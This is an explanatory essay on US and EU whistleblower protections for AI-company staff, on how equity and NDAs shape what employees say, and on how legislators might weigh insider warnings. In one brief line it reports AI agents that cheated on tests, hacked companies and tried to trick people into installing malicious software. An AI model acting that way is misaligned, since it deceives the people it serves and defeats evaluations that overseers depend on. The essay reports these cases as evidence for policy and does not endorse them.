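No single US law protects everyone who warns about AI. The main rules differ in what an employee may report and to whom:

| Law | In force | What it protects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Act | 1935 | Employees who act together over pay and working conditions | Excludes supervisors and contractors |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | August 2011 | Reports to the SEC of possible securities violations | Does not cover lawful safety risks |
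| Defend Trade Secrets Act | May 2016 | Confidential disclosure of trade secrets to officials or lawyers | Only for reporting suspected lawbreaking |
| California's Silenced No More Act | January 2022 | Former staff who discuss unlawful acts at work | Does not cover lawful conduct |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Expanded January 2022 | Reports of violations or of serious public danger | Protects only reports to employers and public bodies |
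| SB 53 | January 2026 | Certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law | Does not cover reports to state legislators |
| EU AI Act, article 87 | August 2026 | Reports of breaches of the act | Does not cover lawful risks |

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, as the SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026) explains. The rule applies to any "person", so private companies must obey it too. The rule could cover a safety problem if, for example, a company told investors that it tested every model thoroughly and an employee knew this was false. An employee who merely thinks the testing should be better has no securities violation to report.

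US labor law is more useful to groups of employees. In February 2023, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers may not even offer ordinary employees severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. Two years later, the board's general counsel withdrew guidance on applying that ruling, and new board majorities often overturn older decisions. The law also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to assign work to others, discipline them or recommend their promotion. That could exclude the manager of a safety team, who may know more about a rushed release than anyone on the team.

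California's Silenced No More Act prevents employers from using exit agreements to hide conduct that an employee reasonably believes was unlawful. It also gives departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have just met that minimum.

SB 53 goes further by covering some dangers that are not illegal. A company may not use a contract to stop certain employees from telling the state attorney general or federal authorities about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues consider the threshold too high, since the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The protection applies only to staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*,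 reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. An engineer on another team who came across the same danger would have to rely on older laws, which mostly require a suspected violation.

New York's law is broader in two ways. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law, and it includes state legislatures and their members in its list of public bodies. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

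The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and they override contracts that would waive a worker's protection. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. An employee in Paris can therefore report that a company skipped a risk assessment the act requires, but has less protection for arguing that the required assessment is too weak.

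Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of the gap in US law. He and senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not the danger is illegal. Federal law has applied that standard to government employees for decades. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

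Neither version had become law by mid-October 2026, when the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the act. The original bill had been in a Senate committee since the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### An employee who wants to tell a legislator

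Suppose a woman in California tests AI models to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. Her company gives testers one week before each release. She thinks they need four, but no law sets a minimum. A state senator is writing a bill on testing, and the tester wants to help.

| What she could tell the senator | Under her NDA | If she also signed a non-disparagement agreement |
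|---|---|---|
| The company's published framework sets no minimum testing time | Allowed | Probably allowed, unless she adds that this is irresponsible |
| The newest model gave useful weapons advice in 12 of 200 trials, and testers ran out of time to find out why | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The state should require four weeks of testing | Allowed | Probably allowed |

She can discuss the published framework because it isn't confidential, but she has to be careful about which parts she picks out. If she urges the senator to ask about biological testing of a particular model, the senator may guess that something went wrong, and the company may argue that she has disclosed it.

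The result of the 200 trials is the most useful thing she knows, but California law gives her little protection if she tells the senator. SB 53 probably covers her job, and it would protect a report to the attorney general if she had reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic, but its list of recipients doesn't include state senators. California's older whistleblower law protects testimony at a legislative hearing, but only about suspected violations of the law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act is also limited to suspected violations. New York law would protect her for telling the senator if she reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific, though she would normally have to try to tell her employer first.

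She should first compare the company's conduct with its published framework. If the framework promises four weeks of testing and the company allows one, she could report a violation of the law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The requirement gives companies an incentive to promise less, but it also makes their published promises useful to employees.

An employee who talks to a senator about a bill can share her opinion of it more easily than anything else. She can say that, in her professional judgment, a certain kind of testing takes at least four weeks, without saying how long her company takes. California has long barred employers from controlling their employees' political activities, and that law should cover asking a senator for new legislation. The First Amendment would not help her against a private company, because it restricts only the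 government.

Even where the law protects her, she would have to prove why she lost her job. A manager could cite her performance or a reorganization, as companies often do. She would be wise to talk to a lawyer first and to keep internal documents off her personal computer, since the company could sue her for copying them even if it could not punish her for making the report.

The senator could reduce the risk by getting a committee to subpoena her. A private contract generally does not excuse a witness from a valid subpoena, and she could answer questions about the trials without volunteering anything. But a senator has to know there is something to ask about, and her NDA makes it hard for her to say so.

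### What reaches policymakers

These restrictions block specific facts more than general opinions, so policymakers often hear that employees are worried but don't get the details they would need to check the reasons.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found the charges made by the signers of "A Right to Warn" thin and suggested confidentiality agreements as one possible explanation. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Records could show who was right about the release, but could not settle his broader charge that OpenAI was "recklessly racing".

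An employee's warning may be vague because of a confidentiality agreement, but some employees have no alarming internal facts to share and are worried about what future systems might do. Jacob Coxon said as much about Anthropic. A legislator cannot tell from a general warning alone whether an NDA kept the employee from giving details or there were none to give.

After OpenAI ended its ban on criticism in May 2024, former employees could criticize the company publicly without breaking an agreement, though they still could not reveal confidential information. An increase in their criticism after that date therefore does not necessarily mean that conditions at OpenAI got worse.

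Legislators can learn something about the missing details without asking anyone to break a contract. They can ask a witness which subjects an agreement covers, whether the witness would say more under subpoena, and which company records would confirm the answer. The answer to Grassley's question about how many OpenAI employees had asked permission to contact federal authorities would have given a measure of hidden concerns without exposing trade secrets. From 2027, SB 53 also requires California's attorney general to publish anonymized yearly summaries of reports from protected safety staff.

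## How company equity affects what staff say

Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing staff choose between their vested equity and the right to criticize the company. Even without such a threat, an employee may hesitate to criticize her company if most of her wealth is in its shares.

### How the shares work

New employees usually get equity that vests in stages, commonly over four years at technology companies, and often with nothing vesting in the first year. If they resign or the company fires them, they normally lose whatever has not vested. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months.

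Many grants are stock options, which let staff buy shares later at a fixed price. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that when Anthropic went public, its staff held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion other equity awards. Someone with 50,000 of those options could pay $145,500 for shares worth $4.15 million at the offering price of $83.

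Such shares are much harder to turn into cash while the company is private. An employee may owe tax on the gain before she can sell anything, which is why Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a financial adviser's guide, tells staff to work out how much cash they will need for taxes. She usually can't sell to whomever she likes, so she has to wait for a tender offer. The company decides when to hold one and who may take part.

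In December 2024, OpenAI let about 400 current and former employees sell shares to the Japanese investment group SoftBank for $210 each (Goldman, Fortune, 2024). The next sale required at least two years' service and excluded its investors (Fortune, 2025). Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026) reports that more than 600 people took part and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. SentiSense's *OpenAI Completes $7B Share Buyback in Preparation for Potential IPO* describes a third large sale in 2026. Anthropic's tender offer was open to people with at least a year's service, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*.

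| Date | Company | Size of sale | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI | $1.5 billion | $157 billion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Less than $6 billion | $350 billion |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | About $7 billion | $852 billion |

All four sales included former employees. Including them is generous, but it also lets a company keep some power over people who have left. OpenAI used that power in 2024 when it threatened to exclude a former employee from future sales.

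### What a public listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. At the offering price, its employees held about $232 billion in equity, an average of $44 million across 5,300 people, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). The average is a poor guide to a typical employee's holdings because the earliest employees own so much. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million each and that 600 held more than $100 million.

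Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results. They can sell more in stages over the next year. The first-day allowance also covered former employees and consultants, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

This makes it harder for a company to punish a critic. Anthropic published the schedule in its prospectus, and a former employee whose shares are free to trade no longer needs the company's invitation to sell them. But the company can still fire a current employee before the rest of her equity vests. Public companies also commonly restrict staff to certain trading periods, and insider trading law bars people from selling based on important facts the public doesn't know. A safety researcher who finds a serious, undisclosed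 flaw may have to keep her shares until the company reveals it.

OpenAI was still private when Anthropic began trading, and its staff still depend on tender offers to sell their shares. The company announced on June 8 that it had filed confidential paperwork for a listing, but it had not decided on timing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

### Losing money from a bill and losing it from retaliation

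Equity could discourage an employee from supporting a bill because the bill might lower the value of her shares, or because her employer might punish her for speaking. A simple example shows how much these two pressures differ in size.

Suppose a woman holds $3 million in equity at a company that opposes a safety bill. The bill would reduce the value of the company by 2 percent, which would cost her $60,000. She is thinking of signing a letter in favor of the bill, and her signature would raise its chance of passing by 0.01 percentage points. Her expected loss from the bill's effect on the share price is:

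$60,000 × 0.0001 = $6

Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the company retaliates and she loses all her equity:

$3,000,000 × 0.01 = $30,000

The second figure is 5,000 times the first. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. If the bill would halve the company's value, her signature would still cost her only $150 in expectation. With the original 2 percent loss, the two pressures would be equal only if the chance of losing everything to retaliation were one in 500,000.

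Losing everything is an extreme assumption, especially since OpenAI promised in 2024 not to cancel vested units. A more realistic risk is being fired. If $1 million of her equity has not vested and signing raises her chance of being fired by 1 percentage point, her expected loss is $10,000. She may also fear a slower career or exclusion from the next tender offer, which this figure does not include.

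The share price matters more to people with real influence over a bill. Each of Anthropic's seven founders held roughly $20 billion in equity at the listing. If a founder's endorsement raised the chance of the same bill by one percentage point, their expected loss would be $4 million. Executives also have to answer to shareholders. So equity may create a disagreement by pushing a company's leaders to oppose a bill, and hide it by making staff afraid to support the bill openly.

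Anonymous signatures offer a rough way to tell the pressures apart. Withholding her name reduces the employee's risk of retaliation but doesn't change the $6. About half of the early signers of "We Will Not Be Divided", the February 2026 letter on military uses of AI, withheld their names, compared with 24 percent for Pacing the Frontier, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. This fits with people worrying more about retaliation when their employer hasn't endorsed a letter. But the February letter also challenged the Pentagon, and some signers may have been more worried about the government than about their managers.

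Equity can also shape what people believe, however little influence one signature has. Someone who has spent years earning shares may find it easier to think that her company is careful and that the bill is badly drafted. Her shares might therefore lead her to oppose the bill even in a completely anonymous survey, without anyone silencing her.

The effect of equity on what staff say is hard to separate from self-selection, since people who trust a company are also more likely to join it and keep its shares. Investors wanted to buy $6 billion of stock in Anthropic's tender offer, but staff sold less because they held on to shares ahead of the listing, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report. Those employees were optimistic about the share price. They may also have been optimistic about the company's conduct, but keeping their shares doesn't show that owning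 them caused that optimism.

### What research on stock options found

The closest research concerns accounting fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined whether companies that misreport their finances give ordinary employees more stock options, and whether those companies then face fewer whistleblowers. It compared the companies' option grants with those of a control group and with their own grants in other years. The sample covered 784 shareholder actions involving 663 companies, according to the finance publication CFO.

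Between the start of the violation and its discovery, the misreporting companies gave ordinary employees options worth an average of 2.49 percent of outstanding shares, compared with 1.62 percent at the control companies. Fortune (2017) reports a smaller difference, 14 percent more options during periods of alleged misreporting, presumably from another of the study's comparisons. Misreporting companies that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

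A plausible reason is that false accounts usually inflate the share price, so an employee with options gains as long as the fraud continues and loses when someone exposes it. Managers who know this could hand out options to keep people quiet.

But the study didn't assign options at random, and a company might have granted more of them because it was short of cash or because its inflated shares were attractive to staff. Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects in a published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*. The sample also consists of companies that shareholders accused of misreporting, so it would miss any fraud that options kept hidden for good.

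Later work partly supports the suspicion that equity affects employees' conduct. In *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) found that increases in ordinary employees' option pay were associated with more earnings management, such as changing business decisions to make results look better. Neither cash shortages nor overvalued shares explained the link, which was weaker where companies faced closer monitoring. Large grants may attract some of that monitoring. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) describes greater attention to financial reporting when ordinary employees receive substantial equity.

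Stock could also encourage whistleblowing. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that long-term shareholders benefit from stopping a fraud before it gets out of control. By the same reasoning, an AI company employee who must hold her shares for five years has a financial reason to report a danger that could ruin the company in year three, while a colleague who plans to sell everything next month has a reason to wait until after the sale to report it.

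The study is better evidence about disclosing facts than about supporting regulation. An employee who exposes a fraud can bring down the share price by herself, so her influence is close to 100 percent, not 0.01 percentage points. An AI employee who reveals that thieves copied the company's best model is in a similar position, but one who says she supports an audit bill is not.

### The letter that brought Altman back

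The best-known example of AI staff acting together while money was at stake is the November 2023 letter in which nearly all of OpenAI's employees demanded Sam Altman's return. According to *Sam Altman says Airbnb’s CEO and a ‘legendary’ VC saved OpenAI* (Rogelberg, 2025), the board had dismissed him for not being "consistently candid".

OpenAI staff had been expecting to sell shares soon. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was arranging a purchase that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Many employees could expect a large payment if he returned, but their equity might be worth nothing if the company collapsed.

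Money alone does not fully explain why staff signed the letter. If they had carried out their threat to join Microsoft, they would have destroyed much of the value they were supposedly trying to protect. Signing made financial sense if they expected the board to give in or Microsoft to compensate them. The letter was also not binding, so signers could have changed their minds.

Many of the same employees could have signed out of loyalty even if the company had no shares. A lot of them liked Altman and believed in what he was building. The board had removed him at a moment of great success and barely told them why. Even someone with no strong opinion of Altman might have concluded that the board was incompetent. Safety researchers also had reason to sign because, if nearly everyone moved to Microsoft, the most advanced work would move with them, and staying at an empty company would accomplish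 little.

Employees also faced peer pressure, which grew as more of them signed. An employee could safely hesitate when 50 colleagues had signed, but once more than 700 had, the few missing names were conspicuous, and anyone who expected Altman to return had a reason to sign. Friends and managers were asking people to sign, and nobody had much time to think.

Almost everyone signed, so the final total can't show whether money or peer pressure mattered more, but the time of each signature would help separate the two explanations. If money was decisive, employees with large vested holdings should have signed sooner than new hires with nothing to sell. If peer pressure mattered most, people should have signed soon after their teammates did, regardless of how much equity they held.

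Ten months later, only 15 OpenAI employees are known to have signed the letter supporting SB 1047. Employees had money, loyalty and peer pressure as reasons to sign the 2023 letter, but signing the 2024 one meant contradicting the chief executive whom nearly all of them had asked to have back. Many of those who didn't sign probably opposed the bill or had no opinion of it, but the total was also lower because the second letter was much harder to sign.

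The 2023 episode also showed that staff with equity can defeat a board meant to put a mission ahead of profit. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's founders and employees together have the formal power to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission. If the trust tried to stop a profitable but risky plan, some of the people deciding whether to overrule it could have tens of millions of dollars at stake.

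### When equity favors regulation

Regulation does not always reduce the value of a large AI company, because some rules have fixed costs that a big company can pay more easily. A $10 million certification process would cost Anthropic 0.06 percent of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz gives for its third quarter of 2026, but it would cost a developer with $100 million in quarterly revenue 10 percent. If that developer left the market, Anthropic would have one fewer competitor.

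Axios' *Behind the Curtain* makes this argument about the proposals that Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis published in the summer of 2026. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded standards body, and Altman wanted an international forum that would certify companies and countries. Because their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle such oversight, critics feared regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves.

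In the worked example, the bill could instead raise the value of the woman's equity. If compliance costs 1 percent of the company's value but weaker competition adds 3 percent, her equity gains $60,000 and her signature is worth an expected $6 to her, which is as trivial as the earlier loss. Retaliation still matters more, but if her company supports the bill, it is the colleagues who oppose it who have reason to keep quiet.

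The argument fits licensing and certification better than it fits SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which impose costs on large companies but not on their smaller rivals. SB 1047 also targeted very expensive models, and the incumbents Google, Meta and OpenAI fought it, so they evidently did not expect to profit from it.

Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, according to Mowshowitz, and would struggle to pay for it if a long pause kept it from releasing better models. Its employees still made up almost half the early signers of Pacing the Frontier. They were asking for a tool that could one day make their shares less valuable, which counts against the idea that they signed to get rich. But the letter didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, and Anthropic has said it would not pace development alone, so the signers' expected financial loss was small.

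Anthropic also told investors in its October share registration that its support for regulation could hurt the business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the possible consequences included investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with visas for staff. Companies list many risks in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that the danger is large. But it is a reason to doubt that every Anthropic employee who supports regulation is raising the value of their shares.

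### Shares already sold

Equity may discourage staff from speaking out while they hold it, and selling it may make them more willing. More than 600 people shared $6.6 billion in OpenAI's October 2025 tender offer, an average of up to $11 million each. A researcher with that much in the bank can afford to lose her job. If the woman in the example sells $2 million of her $3 million in equity, a 1 percent chance of losing what she still holds is an expected loss of $10,000, down from $30,000. She would also have $2 million even if she lost the remaining equity, which may matter more to her than the lower expected loss.

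OpenAI and Anthropic researchers probably sold shares to help pay for their donations to super PACs favoring AI safeguards, since few people could comfortably give $200,000 or more from even a very high salary. The same kind of wealth let Greg Brockman and his wife fund the other side on a much larger scale.

Employees become financially independent of their companies gradually, and companies know that. Fortune describes employee share sales as an important way for start-ups to keep talented people, and a two-year service requirement gives a dissatisfied employee a reason to stay until she qualifies. Anthropic staff could sell at most a tenth of their stock on the first day of trading. Some may become more outspoken in 2027, after they can sell more.

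Others may leave. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo raised that possibility in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* A wave of resignations soon after a large release of shares would be weak evidence of dissent, because some people would quit a job they liked if they no longer needed the money.

### Former employees

People who leave an AI company may still have a financial interest in it. A former OpenAI researcher who calls for strict limits on new models may own equity that those limits would make less valuable. Greed would then be a poor explanation for her views, because she would be arguing against her own financial interest. But if she calls for a licensing system that would keep out OpenAI's smaller rivals, that equity gives her a financial reason to support it.

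A former employee's next job can also give them a financial stake in what they say. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, and employees who make that move usually get equity in a direct competitor. They could then benefit from criticism that drives customers away from OpenAI, even if they sincerely believe it. Someone who starts an AI auditing firm would profit from a law that requires audits.

People who join advocacy groups often take large pay cuts, so money is probably not their motive. But their salaries, reputations and friendships may come to depend on the cause. A policy director whose donors expect warnings about AI would find it awkward to say she had overestimated the danger. At her old company, she might have been under pressure to play down the danger.

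Equity can bias what staff say for or against regulation, depending on the company's position. An OpenAI engineer who publicly supported SB 1047 in September 2024 was risking unvested equity by contradicting the company. By September 2026, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules, so an engineer who supported them was agreeing with the company, and a colleague who thought them wasteful had more reason to say nothing.

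## How much weight policymakers should give staff views

Legislators who hear a warning from an AI company employee rarely know what the employee's contract forbids, how much stock the employee owns, or what colleagues who haven't spoken up think. In autumn 2026, some US officials treated such warnings as grounds for immediate legislation, others dismissed them as panic, and a few used them to decide what to ask the companies for.

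### The case for relying on staff

In late November 2026, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that nobody could safely release the companies' most powerful models. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected several senators' reactions. "The people inside AI companies are sounding the alarm," said Mark Kelly of Arizona, who wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said the alarm was "nearly universal" and called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until the next year. Bernie Sanders cited the same fears in another call for a pause.

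The best reason to listen to staff is that they have seen things outsiders can't. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists data that only the companies hold, including user logs, safety incident reports and internal test results, and argues that this makes it nearly impossible for independent researchers to verify safety claims. The problem may get worse, because half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. Legislators would then have to ask someone inside the company what those models can do.

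Some employees also risk or give up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to keep his right to criticize OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity. People seldom pay that much to say something they don't believe. Critics can reply that a dramatic resignation also brings fame and perhaps a new career, but few people who quit a lab can count on either. The more serious objection is that sincere people can still be wrong.

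Schatz's version of the argument went too far. Axios's reporting is enough to show that a serious internal debate exists, but not that alarm is nearly universal. It relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at two companies that together have about 16,000 people on LinkedIn, and those sources disagreed with each other. Some thought the control problem had a technical fix, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

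### The case for discounting them

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, took the opposite view. He says in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI "is becoming a panic". He also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

A staged resignation would be serious, and records of who contacted Coxon beforehand could help prove or disprove it. But there are better arguments for discounting staff views, and they hold even if the resignation was genuine. Staff who speak out are self-selected, and many of them work together, read the same papers and have the same friends. Ten researchers from one lab may therefore be expressing the opinion of a single social circle.

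Staff may also agree with each other because they have all seen the same alarming test results. A legislator can't tell from their opinions alone whether this is the reason, but can ask each of them what they saw personally and what they heard from others.

A second problem is that staff expertise is limited. Someone who trains models may know little about administrative law, or about what a reporting rule would cost a company with 30 employees. Even within AI, lab staff work on a narrow range of dangers. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 percent of papers from five leading AI companies dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. A committee that listens mostly to lab researchers may hear much more about models escaping control than about bad medical advice. Professors would not necessarily fill the gap, since the figure for six leading universities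 was 6 percent.

Staff are also not accountable if a law they recommend, such as a licensing system, turns out badly. By contrast, voters can remove a legislator who passes a bad law, and regulators can punish a company that lies about its safety practices.

Official positions also have a known source who can be held to them, whereas nobody has to answer for an unnamed employee's opinion. In November, Axios described a view within Anthropic that humanity would inevitably surrender some autonomy to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he thought people should surrender their free will, and argued that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. A legislator can quote that reply back to him a year later.

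A company can be held accountable for a false statement only if someone discovers that it is false. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A company's official position is good evidence of what it will defend in public but much weaker evidence of what happens inside it.

### Dissent as a lead for investigators

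An official who doesn't know whether to believe an employee can still use what she says to decide which records to request. In August 2026, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both companies replied, but neither provided all the information the members had asked for, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

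Staff warnings then allowed Casar to ask more specific questions. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the 11 sets of questions that he and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI on October 29. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives had reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. OpenAI's August reply to Casar had not mentioned any of this.

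The lawmakers did not have to decide whether the two employees had good judgment. If the exchange took place in writing, OpenAI can produce it, along with its monitoring records from those months. Checking an employee's account against records requires much less trust in her than passing a law because she is worried.

California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told The Markup that she had helped add whistleblower protections to SB 1047 in 2024 because insiders reported that nondisclosure terms kept them from speaking out. Anyone with a copy of the contracts could check that complaint.

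Investigations take months, which is a fair objection to them if the danger is close, but legislators can write a bill while they wait for documents. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) combined legislation and investigation in a September letter to Senate leaders, citing whistleblower accounts and AI incidents as reasons to require independent audits, which would make investigation routine.

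Skeptics have the opposite worry, that any unhappy employee could set off an expensive search through a company's files. Officials can limit this risk by first asking only for two dated warnings and the replies to them. This costs a company very little, and officials can use the answer to judge whether a wider request is justified.

Records of events can also support strong measures without reference to staff opinion. When Bores and colleagues asked the labs to agree on a pacing framework, they cited AI agents that had cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, but did not mention employees' views.

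### How far a statement should move a legislator

Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that a lab's testing is inadequate or adequate, and then a researcher there says it is inadequate. How much this should matter depends on how much likelier she would be to say so if it were true:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the statement if the concern is justified ÷ chance of the statement if it is not)

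If staff are twice as likely to make a statement when their concern is justified as when it isn't, a policymaker who starts at even odds that the concern is justified would move to two to one, or a probability of about 67 percent.

People who rely heavily on staff and people who discount them mostly disagree about how much more likely employees are to speak out when a concern is justified than when it isn't. Suppose speaking out is so risky that 2 percent of employees with a justified concern would do it, but only 0.2 percent of those with an unjustified one. The ratio is then ten, so one statement moves even odds that the concern is justified to ten to one. A committed campaigner would have said the same thing whatever the lab did, so her ratio is one and her statement should not change the odds, however distinguished she is.

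If a claim starts at even odds, ten independent statements that are each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raise the odds to 1,024 to one. If nine of the ten people are only repeating what the tenth told them, the odds rise only to two to one. In either case, a newspaper could accurately report that ten insiders support the claim.

Real cases usually fall in between. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) argues that Congress took Coxon seriously, after ignoring earlier warnings from prominent researchers, because Evan Hubinger backed him within hours. Two more Anthropic researchers then backed him too. Four independent statements, each with a likelihood ratio of two, would turn even odds into 16 to one, but these four people shared an employer, and three were responding to the first.

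Hubinger's statement was still valuable new evidence about whether Anthropic had a plan for controlling superintelligence, since as the company's head of alignment science he was better placed than Coxon to know. His estimate of the chance of extinction was less independent, because he and Coxon had probably heard many of the same arguments.

### What silence means

Most employees never say anything in public. Suppose only 5 percent of employees with a justified concern would speak, and none without one would. If an employee is as likely as not to have a justified concern, her silence lowers that probability only from 50 percent to about 49 percent, because 95 percent of employees with such a concern would also stay silent.

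A well-known result in economics seems to imply that silence should count for much more. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) showed that buyers will expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavorable to his product.

To see why, imagine sellers whose products have grades from 1 to 10, all equally common. Sellers can prove their grade for free but can't lie about it. If buyers assumed that a silent seller had an average product, worth 5.5, everyone with a grade of 6 or more would do better by revealing it. The silent sellers would then have grades from 1 to 5, averaging 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would reveal theirs too. This continues until only the sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by revealing their grade. Buyers can therefore assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

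The reasoning breaks down when sellers must pay to prove their grades. If proof costs the equivalent of two points, the process stops with sellers graded 1 to 5 still silent. A seller with a 5 would have 3 left after paying, which is no better than the 3 that buyers already offer silent sellers. If a contract forbids all sellers to speak, sellers of every grade from 1 to 10 are silent, so buyers learn nothing from their silence. Bertomeu works out more generally when full disclosure still occurs despite reporting costs.

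A legislator can't infer much from an AI company employee's silence. The employee may lose her job for speaking, and her confidentiality agreement usually covers good test results as well as bad ones, so she can't publicly reassure the legislator either. The legislator also may not know whether she has any relevant information, whereas buyers know that a seller has seen his own product. An engineer who says nothing about biological weapons tests may never have seen one.

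Uncertainty about the listener can also keep people quiet. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) studies speakers who don't know what their audience wants to hear. An employee may not know whether a senator's staff will welcome her account, ignore it or mention it to her company's lobbyist. Even people with good news sometimes keep it to themselves. The paper cites research finding that the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose their ratings.

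Milgrom's result applies much better to companies. OpenAI knows whether employees warned its executives about monitoring, Congress knows that OpenAI has this information, and OpenAI can easily answer. Its reply to Casar's August questions did not mention such warnings, which was a good reason for suspicion if he had asked about them and a weaker one if he had not.

The silence of many employees can be strong evidence that a problem doesn't exist, but it is much weaker if they may share a reason to keep quiet. Suppose 100 testers would all have seen a certain flaw if it existed, and each would independently have had a 5 percent chance of revealing it. The chance that all of them would keep quiet is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent, so their silence would move even odds to about 169 to one against the flaw. But if there is a 50 percent chance that the same contract or fear would silence all of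 them, the odds are only about two to one against it.

Legislators should also consider how many employees stay silent when they weigh criticism from those who speak. If each of a company's 5,000 employees has a 0.2 percent chance of speaking out when the testing is bad and a 0.1 percent chance when it is fine, a legislator should expect about ten critics in the first case and five in the second. The existence of at least one critic is then almost no evidence that the testing is bad, because the chance of that is above 99 percent either way.

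Ten critics are better evidence than one, but they don't justify odds of 1,024 to one that the testing is flawed, even if all ten are independent. The other 4,990 employees said nothing, and each was very slightly more likely to stay silent if the testing is fine. Together, their silence reduces the odds to about seven to one.

### Facts, forecasts and policy preferences

Insider access helps most with facts. The two OpenAI employees reportedly described a particular weakness in monitoring before a breach that the company was slow to notice. That makes it unlikely that they invented the complaint.

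But employees at big companies raise many internal warnings, and reporters naturally write about the ones that came true. If OpenAI staff raised 200 concerns that year and two of them anticipated the breach, their record is less impressive than those two warnings suggest on their own. Investigators should ask for every safety concern that staff raised over the same period, including those that came to nothing.

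Confidentiality agreements cover what testers learn about unreleased models, so legislators should be slow to conclude that such a model is safe because none of its testers has complained.

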